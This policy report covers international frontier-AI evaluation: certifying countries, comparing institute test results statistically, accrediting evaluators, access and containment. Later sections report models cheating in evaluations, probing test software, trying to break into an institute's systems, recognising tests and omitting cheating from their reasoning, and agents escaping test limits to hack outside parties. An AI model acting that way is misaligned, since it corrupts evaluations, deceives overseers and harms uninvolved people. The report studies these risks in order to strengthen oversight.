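The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members review existing research and write reports that do not prescribe policy. They do not test models or set standards, so they could tell governments how good the evidence on a type of test is, but not whether to trust a particular result. The panel represents far more countries than the G7, although the United States voted against appointing its members.

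#### Certifying countries

In 2023, Robert Trager and others proposed an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions (countries and other territories that make their own AI rules). National regulators would still license and inspect developers, and the organisation would check whether those regulators met agreed minimum standards, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits aviation authorities.

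The organisation would add penalties that ICAO lacks. Participating countries would ban imports of products that contain AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and would stop exporting inputs such as specialised chips to those jurisdictions. These penalties would give a country a strong reason to regulate well even if it cared little about safety. The organisation could also leave companies' secrets with national regulators, which would make governments more likely to accept it.

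#### New organisations and treaties

Also in 2023, Lewis Ho and others, including Trager, described four possible institutions. A commission would build scientific agreement about advanced AI, which the UN panel now partly does. A governance organisation, the only one of the four that resembles a regulator, would set international standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance. A partnership of governments and companies would spread access to the technology, and a joint research project would give safety researchers models and computing power. Their roles would conflict if one institution took on all four, since a body that promotes access to AI has a reason to play down its dangers, as Japan's economy ministry did with nuclear power.

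Two treaty proposals from 2025 go much further. One, by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, would require audits of models above a computing threshold and of developers' security and governance. An international network of safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. UK AISI and its counterparts would gain a power that most of them lack even in their own countries.

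Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence an extinction risk, drafted an agreement that would ban training with more than 10^24 operations. California's threshold for regulating a model is 100 times higher. Under the agreement, evaluating new frontier models would matter much less because nobody could legally train them. Inspectors would spend most of their time on chips and data centres.

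#### The Manchester Compact

On 22 September 2026, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI, according to Stan. On 30 November, Britain offered a way to start when the Prime Minister's Office announced that it would use the country's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses.

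Unlike the Network, the G20 includes both the United States and China. But it works by consensus and has no inspectors, so a compact could easily endorse "independent checks" without defining what makes them independent. The UK could supply some of the technical detail. Its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) said in October that it would work with developers on best practice that might later inform formal standards. Britain's position would be stronger if UK AISI had a legal right to carry out the Compact's checks at home.

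### Two workable combinations

#### Agreements and existing powers

The first combination needs no new treaty or act of Congress. The Network would set minimum test methods and reporting rules. CAISI and UK AISI would each test a model before release, under multi-year agreements that also cover internal models. The Standards Authority would write incident-reporting rules and certify auditors, if its founders accepted public-interest and foreign members. The EU AI Office would treat the results as evidence and use its legal powers if a developer ignored them. The Manchester Compact could commit other governments to the same minimum methods and rules.

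If Kestrel took over the simulated network in both institutes' tests, the developer would learn of it before launch, and so would EU officials if the agreements allowed it. People who had not written the method would also judge the result.

The weakness is that every step before release depends on consent. A developer could refuse to share Kestrel, or the White House could stop it from sharing the model with the UK. The Commission could still restrict the model in Europe, but only after its release. Still, most of this could start in 2027, and trying it would at least show which parts need to be required by law.

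#### National licences and certified countries

In the second combination, each country with frontier developers would create a statutory regulator that could delay a release. A separate public body would write the standards, government institutes and qualified outsiders would run the tests, and developers could appeal to a court. An international organisation would certify each country's system, and its members would restrict AI products from countries without a certificate.

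This would stop Kestrel before launch if its home regulator did its job. If the regulator repeatedly allowed dangerous models to launch, the country would risk losing its certificate and its export markets.

That penalty may be too large to use. Withdrawing the United States' certificate would cut the other members off from many of the best models, and the US government could retaliate by restricting their supply of chips. The certifier would be under great pressure to overlook American failings while punishing smaller countries for similar ones. Smaller penalties would help, such as extra foreign tests for every model from a country whose regulator had failed a review. Congress would still have to create an American regulator, and the United States would have to let foreigners inspect it.

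## Agreeing how to measure

Both combinations rely on institutes being able to compare their results. If CAISI and UK AISI tested Kestrel in the same week and reported different scores, officials in Brussels would need to know whether the difference came from the tests, from chance, or from the developer giving each institute a different version of the model.

To find out, the institutes have to fix nine things, or at least record how they handled each one:

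| What to fix | How two institutes could differ |
|---|---|
| Construct (the ability being measured) | One tests finding a flaw in a program, the other a whole attack |
| Test items | One picks harder questions |
| Prompts | One explains the task more clearly |
| Tools | One lets the model run code or search the web |
| Compute budget | One stops at 10 million tokens, the other at 100 million |
| Elicitation effort | One improves its prompts for a day, the other for a month |
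| Grading | One gives credit for partly correct answers |
| Uncertainty | One runs each task once, the other ten times |
| Reporting | One leaves out the model version or whether safeguards were on |

Institutes first need to agree on which ability they are measuring. If one measures whether a model can find a security flaw and the other measures whether it can take over a network, their scores won't be comparable, even if both use the same token limits and call the ability "cyber capability".

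Published reports often lack these details. *Audit Cards* (2025) examined 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 and found only seven that stated the evaluators' resources, such as their level of access, computing power and time.

A shared format for reporting results would fix much of this with little effort. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes a data format that records who produced a result, which model they tested, which settings they used and how to interpret the score. It can also hold the model's answer to every prompt, which makes it quite similar to the common application file that drug regulators use.

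### When graders disagree

Suppose two graders each mark 90% of a model's answers as refusals, and they agree with each other on 90% of the answers. That sounds good, but two graders who handed out marks at random in the same proportions would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A statistic called Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected from chance:

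alpha ≈ (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) proposes a minimum alpha of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety and 0.80 for scores used to decide whether a developer can deploy a model. The two graders' alpha would be well below all three. These minimums are conventions, and graders can agree perfectly while making the same mistake. Institutes therefore also need human experts to mark a sample of the answers.

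### Could the difference be luck?

Suppose two institutes test the same model, each on its own random sample of 200 questions from a large pool. One finds that the model answers 60% correctly and the other finds 52%. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance, is:

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 200 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 200) ≈ 0.05, or 5 percentage points

The 8-point gap is about 1.6 standard errors. If the two institutes' methods were equivalent, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in ten. The 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from about −2 to 18 points, so the institutes can't yet conclude their methods give different results.

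They would need many more questions to detect a small difference reliably. For scores near 50%, the number that each institute needs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection, or power, at 80%. With only 200 questions each, the institutes would detect a true gap of 5 points about 17% of the time.

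Institutes can reduce the standard error with much less work by using the same questions than by using more of them. Suppose both use the same 200 questions, and the model answers 100 correctly at both institutes, 20 only at the first and 4 only at the second. The scores are still 60% and 52%, but the standard error falls to about 2.4 points because neither institute can have drawn an easier sample. An 8-point gap would then be strong evidence that the prompts, tools or grading differ.

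The problem is worse for long agent tests because each run is expensive. One version of Claude Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and the other in 6 of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. UK AISI would need about 40 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 30% and 60%. At 100 million tokens per run, that could take 4 billion tokens per version.

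Evaluators can improve some statistics without more testing. ISED wants almost every evaluation to include a confidence interval, and calculates that a score of 83 out of 100 has one from 74% to 89%. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), separates a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Governments usually need the wider measure, since real attackers won't restrict themselves to the benchmark. ExecutiveGov reports that the paper's preferred statistical models can measure uncertainty more precisely, provided that evaluators specify them correctly.

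### How the Network developed

The Network is the main international forum for settling these questions. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits CAISI with founding it in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

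The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. By February 2026 it had its present name, which drops "safety" and describes the work as measurement. The change probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay. In a notice, NIST says that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Governments that don't share those aims can still agree on how to calculate a confidence interval.

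In December 2025 the members met companies and researchers in San Diego. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement that followed. For example, evaluators should state their purpose in advance, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, check their results for faults and consider different languages. The members and industry had not settled how flexible a report template should be, what evaluators should keep secret, or whether every evaluation should start from a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm.

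Agreeing on a practice is easier than agreeing on its details. Countries A and B in the Kestrel example could both support reporting the token limit and still use limits that differ by a factor of ten.

The UK became the Network's coordinator for 2026 and set out to turn the points of agreement into detailed guidance. The members completed their first document in July, when they met in Seoul.

### The July 2026 guidance, step by step

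The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote the document for third-party evaluators who use existing tests and grade the answers automatically. It advises them to work in this order:

1. Decide why the evaluation is needed, define the ability to be measured, and explain why the chosen tasks measure it.
2. Survey existing benchmarks. Read some of the questions, and check their difficulty, quality and number, and whether the model may have seen them in training.
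3. Design the protocol, which covers the questions, prompts, settings and scoring. Balance comparability, realism and cost.
4. Elicit the model's ability. Try out prompts and settings on one part of the questions, and keep another part unseen for the final score.
5. Write the code in separate modules and number each version.
6. Start with small runs to catch faults, then do the full run. Save the model's answers, the grader's decisions, and the model version and settings.
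7. Read transcripts and look for bugs, unintended refusals, cheating and signs that the model knew it was in a test. Report the uncertainty.

Step 4 prevents a common error. If testers try 50 prompts on a set of questions and report the best score from that same set, some of the improvement is luck. The Network suggests using a few questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score.

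This split conflicts with the need for large samples. A test of 200 questions would leave about 50 for the final score, and the standard error of the difference between two institutes would double to 10 points. Each institute would need a test of 6,280 questions to keep 25%, or 1,570, for the final score. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute numbers matter more. For a comparison between countries, it would be better to fix the number of questions for the final score first and tune on the rest.

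Scores for the same model can also differ depending on which company hosts it. Hosts can set different limits on how much text the model can read, or run a compressed version that performs worse. Under the guidance, evaluators are to record who hosted the model and investigate if their scores differ substantially from published ones.

*Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, does not cover safeguard, agent, propensity or uplift tests. It also leaves out building new tests, interpreting results, expert assessments and open-world evaluations.

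Leaving out interpretation is understandable because ten governments would struggle to agree on which score is dangerous. They could still agree on the statistics, such as how large a gap between two scores has to be to count as real.

Uplift studies would benefit from common rules too. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a developer updating a model during or after a trial, so that nobody can repeat the trial with the original model. It also notes that when researchers repeat social and behavioural studies, the effects they find are on average less than half the original size. A government should therefore be cautious about a single study that finds a large uplift.

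### How it fits with other standards

The Network built its guidance on NIST AI 800-2, a draft that NIST published in January 2026 and opened for comments until the end of March. Both documents are voluntary. NIST's draft has three parts, on choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network's document adds advice on elicitation but leaves out some of the analysis covered in NIST's third part.

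Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urged NIST to consider its researchers' findings on the reliability of agents. Agents with the same average score can differ in reliability. One agent might always succeed on six out of ten tasks and always fail the other four, while another might succeed 60% of the time on each task. Both would score 60%, but an attacker who can try repeatedly would probably prefer the second.

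The EU's Code of Practice requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the score reflects the model's ability and not a fault in the test. The setup error that gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start weakened the internal validity of its evaluation. External validity means the result holds in real conditions, which is doubtful when the test network is undefended. Reproducibility means another team can obtain the same result.

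A developer that followed the Network's guidance would have good records of automated question-and-answer tests to show the EU AI Office, but it would need other guidance for agent tests. The AI Act requires state-of-the-art evaluation without defining it in detail. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) suggests that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, could help scientists agree on what meets that standard.

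Formal standards are less closely related to frontier testing. The joint ISO/IEC committee on AI is developing a series on testing AI systems, ISO/IEC 42119. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing standards to support the AI Act, but for high-risk systems rather than general-purpose models. In 2025, NIST outlined a general testing framework that would fit with the ISO/IEC standards. These projects could give evaluators common terms, but they are unlikely to set detailed test conditions, such as how many tokens a model can use in a test on a simulated network.

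### What the joint tests found

The Network's members also ran a pilot joint test in November 2024, testing Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, several languages and whether it invented facts about a text it had been given. According to NIST, they documented their methods to see how differences affected the results, and ran the model on two software platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect. Software is an easily overlooked cause of different results. Two platforms can format the same question differently, or one can mark an answer right that the other marks wrong.

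The second exercise, in early 2025, was much larger. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes tests of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. These tests used 6,000 translated prompts. The Network also put more than 130,000 cybersecurity prompts to Mistral Large and ran 40 agent tasks on it.

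The clearest cause of disagreement was grading. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that automated graders differed materially from human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. A bigger sample would not have helped, because a grader that misclassifies polite Japanese refusals will do so however many answers it grades.

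The third exercise covered agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led those on cybersecurity. The European Commission reports that the Network published the results to accompany its meeting in Vancouver in July 2025. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* names participants from all ten members except the United States.

All three exercises were useful for finding faults in methods, but the lead institutes ran most of the tests, so the exercises did not show whether two institutes working separately would reach the same result. A later test by Singapore and South Korea comes closer to showing this. *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (Singapore AISI, 2026) describes how the two institutes tested whether agents could do ordinary jobs without leaking private data. Both used the same 12 tasks, in areas such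 as customer support and office work, but each built its own testing system. Language models played the users. Because the tasks were the same, any disagreement between the institutes has to come from their systems, their graders or chance.

Britain has done similar work with its closest partners. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. In October, the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) announced that the two countries would explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges.

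When two institutes disagree, they can find the cause by swapping one part of the evaluation at a time. In the example with scores of 60% and 52%, the first institute could start by marking the second's saved answers. If it gave them 59%, most of the gap would come from grading. If it also gave them 52%, the institutes could swap prompts next. Regrading is the best first step because it takes little effort and requires no further access to the model.

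### Leaked questions and saturated tests

Even institutes that agree on all nine points can get a misleading result. Published test questions may end up in the training data of later models, which can then score well from memory. ISED recommends withholding a large share of the questions and comparing a model's scores on the public and private ones. If a model scored 80% on the public questions and 65% on equally difficult private ones, the testers should suspect a leak and rely on the lower score.

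PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has started a programme to test models on data they have not seen, beginning with models that work with both images and text.

Keeping test questions secret makes comparison harder, though. The less resource-intensive comparison described above requires two institutes to use the same questions, and every institute that holds them is another place they could leak from. A few institutes could share a private set and replace part of it each year, except for biological weapons tests, where every extra copy is too risky.

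A test is saturated when the best models all score so highly that it no longer distinguishes between them. UK AISI's hardest network, Zero Energy, may already have reached this point. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved it in every run that finished, so their success rates don't show which is better. The models could still differ in speed, cost or the defences they can overcome. A saturated test can still show whether a model has crossed a threshold, but regulators will need a harder test to measure how far past the threshold it is.

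### Models that cheat or recognise a test

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as breaking a task's rules or going outside its scope to reach the goal. The institute used a language model to read the record of each run and flag such actions. Constantin gives the rates, from 475 runs of each model:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to cheat |
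|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Chance could explain the differences between the three OpenAI models, but probably not the gap between the highest and lowest rates. The institute found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less. It treats the figures as minimums because its monitor may have missed some attempts.

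Models searched the web for solutions, attacked systems outside the task and probed the testing software for answers. A setup mistake made one task impossible, and the model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

Cheating affects comparisons between institutes because they may count it differently. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 50 succeed without cheating, 12 succeed by cheating and 38 fail. An institute that misses the cheating reports a score of 62%. One that counts the 12 attempts as failures reports 50%, and one that excludes them reports 57%. Rules also differ between tests, and some allow a model to find a solution online while others treat this as cheating. Institutes should therefore agree on the rules and publish the number of attempts flagged as cheating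 alongside the score.

Asking the model does not reliably reveal cheating. In UK AISI's tests, models called their cheating wrong less than half the time, and often did not mention it in the reasoning they wrote while working. The institute reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and believes the published results include no successful cheating. This review takes time, so testers with only four days may have to choose between checking transcripts and running more tests.

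It is even harder to correct for a model recognising that it is being tested. The Network asks evaluators to report when a model mentions that it may be in a test, but warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. If two institutes use similar setups and the model recognises both as tests, both could get the same falsely reassuring score. Agreement between very different tests is therefore much better evidence than agreement between copies of one test, particularly for propensity tests.

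### When to fix a test and when to change it

A fixed test is best for following a trend, so UK AISI keeps its limit of 2.5 million tokens on one set of tasks. Fixed methods also help small institutes that have no time to design their own, and developers who want to know in advance how governments will test a model. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* suggests that AI companies could begin by agreeing on how to run public benchmarks and publishing a joint report of the scores.

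But when a test is fixed, evaluators may keep using a poor measure because they have old scores to compare with. Automation makes this more likely. The Network warns that evaluators who want automatic grading may choose abilities that software can score easily over the ones they care about. A quiz about viruses is easy to mark, so it could become the standard measure of biological risk even if evaluators learn little from it about whether a model helps someone in a laboratory.

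NIST's more recent draft, AI 200-2, moves away from uniform tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for organisations to design evaluations around their own objectives. This suits a hospital and a bank choosing systems for different purposes, but two governments deciding whether the same model is dangerous need evaluations that have more in common.

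Each institute could run two tests. The first would be a short common test with identical questions, settings and grading, to check whether the institute's equipment and staff produce the same results as everyone else's. In the second, the institute would use its own methods to try to get the most out of the model. If the institutes matched on the common test but one found a dangerous ability in the second, the others should take the finding seriously, since poor testing would be a less likely explanation.

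The Network should replace the common test when leading models all score near the top, when results on private questions show that the test has leaked, or when transcripts show that models often recognise the test. Institutes should run the old and new tests together for one generation of models. If Kestrel scored 95% on the old test and 40% on the new one, officials would then know that the score fell because the new test was harder, and would not conclude that the model was safer.

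## Qualifying the evaluators

Giving two institutes the same test shows whether their scores agree. Officials abroad also have to decide whether to trust an evaluator's results on a test that nobody else has run. Other industries rely on accreditation for this, because officials cannot inspect every laboratory, but frontier AI still largely lacks it. Brundage (2026), writing with researchers at 27 other institutions, argues that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or company accounts.

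### How accreditation works

Britain's national accreditor is UKAS, and the United States has several, including ANAB. A laboratory applies to be accredited for a list of tests, called its scope. Assessors read its procedures, question its staff and watch them run a test, and the laboratory has to correct any serious faults before it qualifies. The accreditor publishes the scope, comes back for regular checks and can suspend the laboratory if its work gets worse.

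A laboratory accredited to measure lead in water needs separate accreditation to measure bacteria. Similarly, a team qualified to run automated biology quizzes would have to qualify separately to run agents on a simulated network.

Laboratories also take proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends them all the same sample and compares their results. A common way to score them is:

z = (laboratory's result − reference value) / allowed standard deviation

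Suppose an organiser trains an open-weight model to solve 60% of some tasks when testers prompt it well, but far fewer when they prompt it carelessly. If the allowed standard deviation is 5 points, a laboratory that reports 47% gets a z-score of −2.6. A score more than 2 from zero is a warning, and more than 3 is a failure. This laboratory should find out what went wrong with its elicitation before anyone relies on its finding that a model is safe.

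ISO and IEC have separate standards for the different jobs:

| Standard | Whom it covers | Possible job in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | Run a defined test and report the score with its uncertainty |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Examine a developer's test site or records and judge them against requirements |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products | Certify that one version of a model meets a written requirement |
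| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Bodies that certify management systems | Certify how a company manages AI risk |
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditors | Check all the bodies above |

An evaluator that ran Kestrel ten times on the simulated network would need to meet ISO/IEC 17025. If the evaluator instead visited the developer to check whether staff followed their own containment rules, ISO/IEC 17020 would fit better, because it lets inspectors use professional judgement where no measurement exists. ISO/IEC 17065 becomes useful only when a government has written a requirement that a model can pass or fail. Under that standard, people who took part in evaluating a product may not decide whether to certify it.

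The standards also limit conflicts of interest. A body that advises a company on its management system must normally wait at least two years before certifying that system, and accreditors may not sell the services they accredit.

The laboratory standard is hardest to apply to frontier AI where it requires laboratories to validate their methods. A water laboratory can test its method on a sample with a known amount of added lead, but nobody can prepare a model with a known chance of escaping human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature because no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Accreditors could therefore start with automated question tests and simulated networks, where success is fairly clear, and leave propensity tests to researchers for now.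 They can also grant a flexible scope, which lets a laboratory update its methods within a field without reapplying. This would help laboratories replace tests that saturate within months.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The certificate AI companies are most likely to advertise is for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. Auditors check whether the company assigns responsibility for AI risks, assesses those risks, keeps records and corrects its failures. The company chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers. Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets extra requirements for the bodies that do these audits, but it does not qualify them as testing laboratories.

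Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Fifteen months later it held back Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's abilities. The certificate concerned how the company managed risk rather than what its models could do, so the two events were consistent. Good management does help an evaluator a little, because a company with poor records may not be able to say which version of a model it supplied for testing.

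### Competence for the particular test

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes, from the developers' side, the different jobs that outside assessors do. Repeating a developer's test requires a specialist in the risk, a near-identical version of the model, and the original prompts and scoring rules. An assessor who reviews the test's design can work from documents, but won't catch mistakes that happen only when the test runs. A third job is to investigate the same question with the assessor's own methods, which requires the skill to develop them.

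An accreditor should examine the people who will do the particular job, including those who interpret the results. A review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, shows why. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. The staff survey used as evidence had too few participants and response options, and Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR relied instead on later evidence, including its own tests. An assessor who checked only whether the conclusion was true would have approved a weak argument, and Anthropic might have used the same survey for a more dangerous model.

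### Independence, and who pays for it

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) proposes that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR would meet most of these criteria. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR is funded by donations and refuses payment for its work, though developers give it access and free tokens.

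In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR is also small, and Anthropic can end its access. Anthropic's control over access seems the most serious problem, because stricter rules on social ties would not prevent even a completely impartial evaluator from losing access after an unwelcome report.

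Public bodies have conflicts of interest too. In September 2026 the chair of a Commons committee objected that the head of ARIA, a British government research funder, planned to stay in the post while taking a lobbying role at Anthropic. The House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) asks whether some conflicts are too large to manage through recusal. A government institute that tests Anthropic's models should answer that question before it hires anyone.

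Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may conduct them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the same firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and publish a favourable report. Desai heads Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business from stricter qualifications, but the criticism is fair. Six companies are hiring auditors by the end of December, and two of them could keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality.

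As an alternative, the Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, under Order 14409. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work. The proposal copies FedRAMP, the programme through which American agencies approve cloud services after an outside assessment. Cloud companies usually hire their own FedRAMP assessors, so the research centres would be more independent of industry than those assessors. Foreign governments may trust the centres less because of their ties to the Defense Department.

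Developers could also pool their money. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start because philanthropic support is unpredictable. An evaluator would then no longer depend on one customer, though it might still depend on the industry.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Main weakness |
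|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor under the Accord | Developer | Developer | The developer can pick a lenient firm |
| METR at Anthropic | Developer, by invitation | Donors, with tokens from the developer | The developer can end the access |
| Common fund | Depends on who runs the fund | Developers together | The industry may control the fund |
| Federally funded research centre | Government | Taxpayers | Close ties to the agencies that use the results |
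| Assignment by a regulator | Regulator, from an accredited list | Developer, through a fixed fee | Needs a law |

Who chooses the evaluator probably matters more than who pays. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, from BABL AI, a company that sells audits, explains that a regulator or another third party may commission an assessment of a company under ISAE 3000, an established international assurance standard. Kestrel's developer could therefore pay for a test without choosing who ran it, so it would gain nothing by looking for the most lenient laboratory.

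### What each level of access can establish

Auditors of AI systems usually get only the public interface and rarely see training data or model code, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that evaluators often have little information or time. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, so a regulator has to decide which conclusions it needs and then work out what access they require.

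| Access | What an evaluator can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What a user or attacker can get from the released version | Abilities hidden by safeguards |
| Version with reduced safeguards | What the model can do with good elicitation | Whether the model recognises the test |
| Full written reasoning, and permission to train the model further | Whether it writes about being tested, and whether training brings out a hidden ability | Concealment that leaves no written trace |
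| Weights and internal activity | Whether good behaviour coincides with internal signs that the model recognises a test | How the developer uses the model |
| Internal records and staff | Whether the developer's practices and public statements match its evidence | Anything the company did not record or show |

Access through the public interface may be enough to test a model's safeguards, but it clearly isn't enough to test for loss of control. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deception, argues that evaluators need to look inside models that can recognise a test. Even with that access, researchers do not yet understand a model's internal activity well enough to use it to prove that the model is safe.

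Access also has to last long enough. UK AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra, whereas METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff and included around fifteen interviews. The team saw data on computing power, staff numbers, the use of AI in research, and scores for models that Anthropic had not released. METR's own list of that data, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also includes forecasts of a future model's results.

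METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

The main public measurement is a combined benchmark index. Anthropic's scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR used models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

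No test through a public interface could have produced this finding, because it depends on models the public cannot use and on how the company's researchers work. METR could also compare Anthropic's public risk report from August with the private version. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public report said AI was making research faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private one gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

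METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The phrase "Not yet by a factor of 2" was probably accurate, but it was much less informative than "about 2" would have been.

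### Security

An evaluator with deep access to a model becomes a target for thieves. ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to keep their clients' information confidential, but a team holding an unreleased model that lacks safeguards needs much stronger defences than a laboratory that tests water.

METR had two security incidents in 2026. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR (2026) believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either case. An accreditor should treat this disclosure as partly good news, since an evaluator that reports no attacks may not have noticed them.

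Evaluators also have confidential material, such as private test questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that any arrangement has to protect both sides. A developer can protect its own information by having evaluators work in its offices. Anthropic did this with six METR employees, who used its equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Less data leaves the building, but a company that owns the computers could in principle see what its evaluators are looking at. An accreditor should ask whether evaluators have somewhere else to keep their private tests and draft findings.

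### Containment

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got round the limits of a test, communicated through a message board they were not supposed to use, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That month, models in UK AISI's cyber tests took the 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. OpenAI and UK AISI both had a great deal of expertise in AI hacking, and the outsiders affected in both cases had not agreed to take part. METR reported in August that an initial scan of its own records had found no agents hacking third parties.

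Containment is a part of competence, because a test that leaks is also a bad measurement. If an agent can get answers or extra computing power from outside, its score no longer shows what it can do under the stated conditions. An accreditor should therefore refuse a scope for agent tests unless the evaluator can show that:

- its network blocks every outside connection that staff have not specifically allowed;
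- the test environment contains no real passwords or accounts;
- someone watches the runs live and can stop them at once;
- a separate team has tried to break out of the environment.

Live monitoring is expensive, but rare failures become likely over many runs. UK AISI's study of cheating covered 2,375 runs. If one run in a thousand led to an escape, independently of the others, the chance of at least one escape in a study of that size would be:

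1 − 0.999^2,375 ≈ 91%

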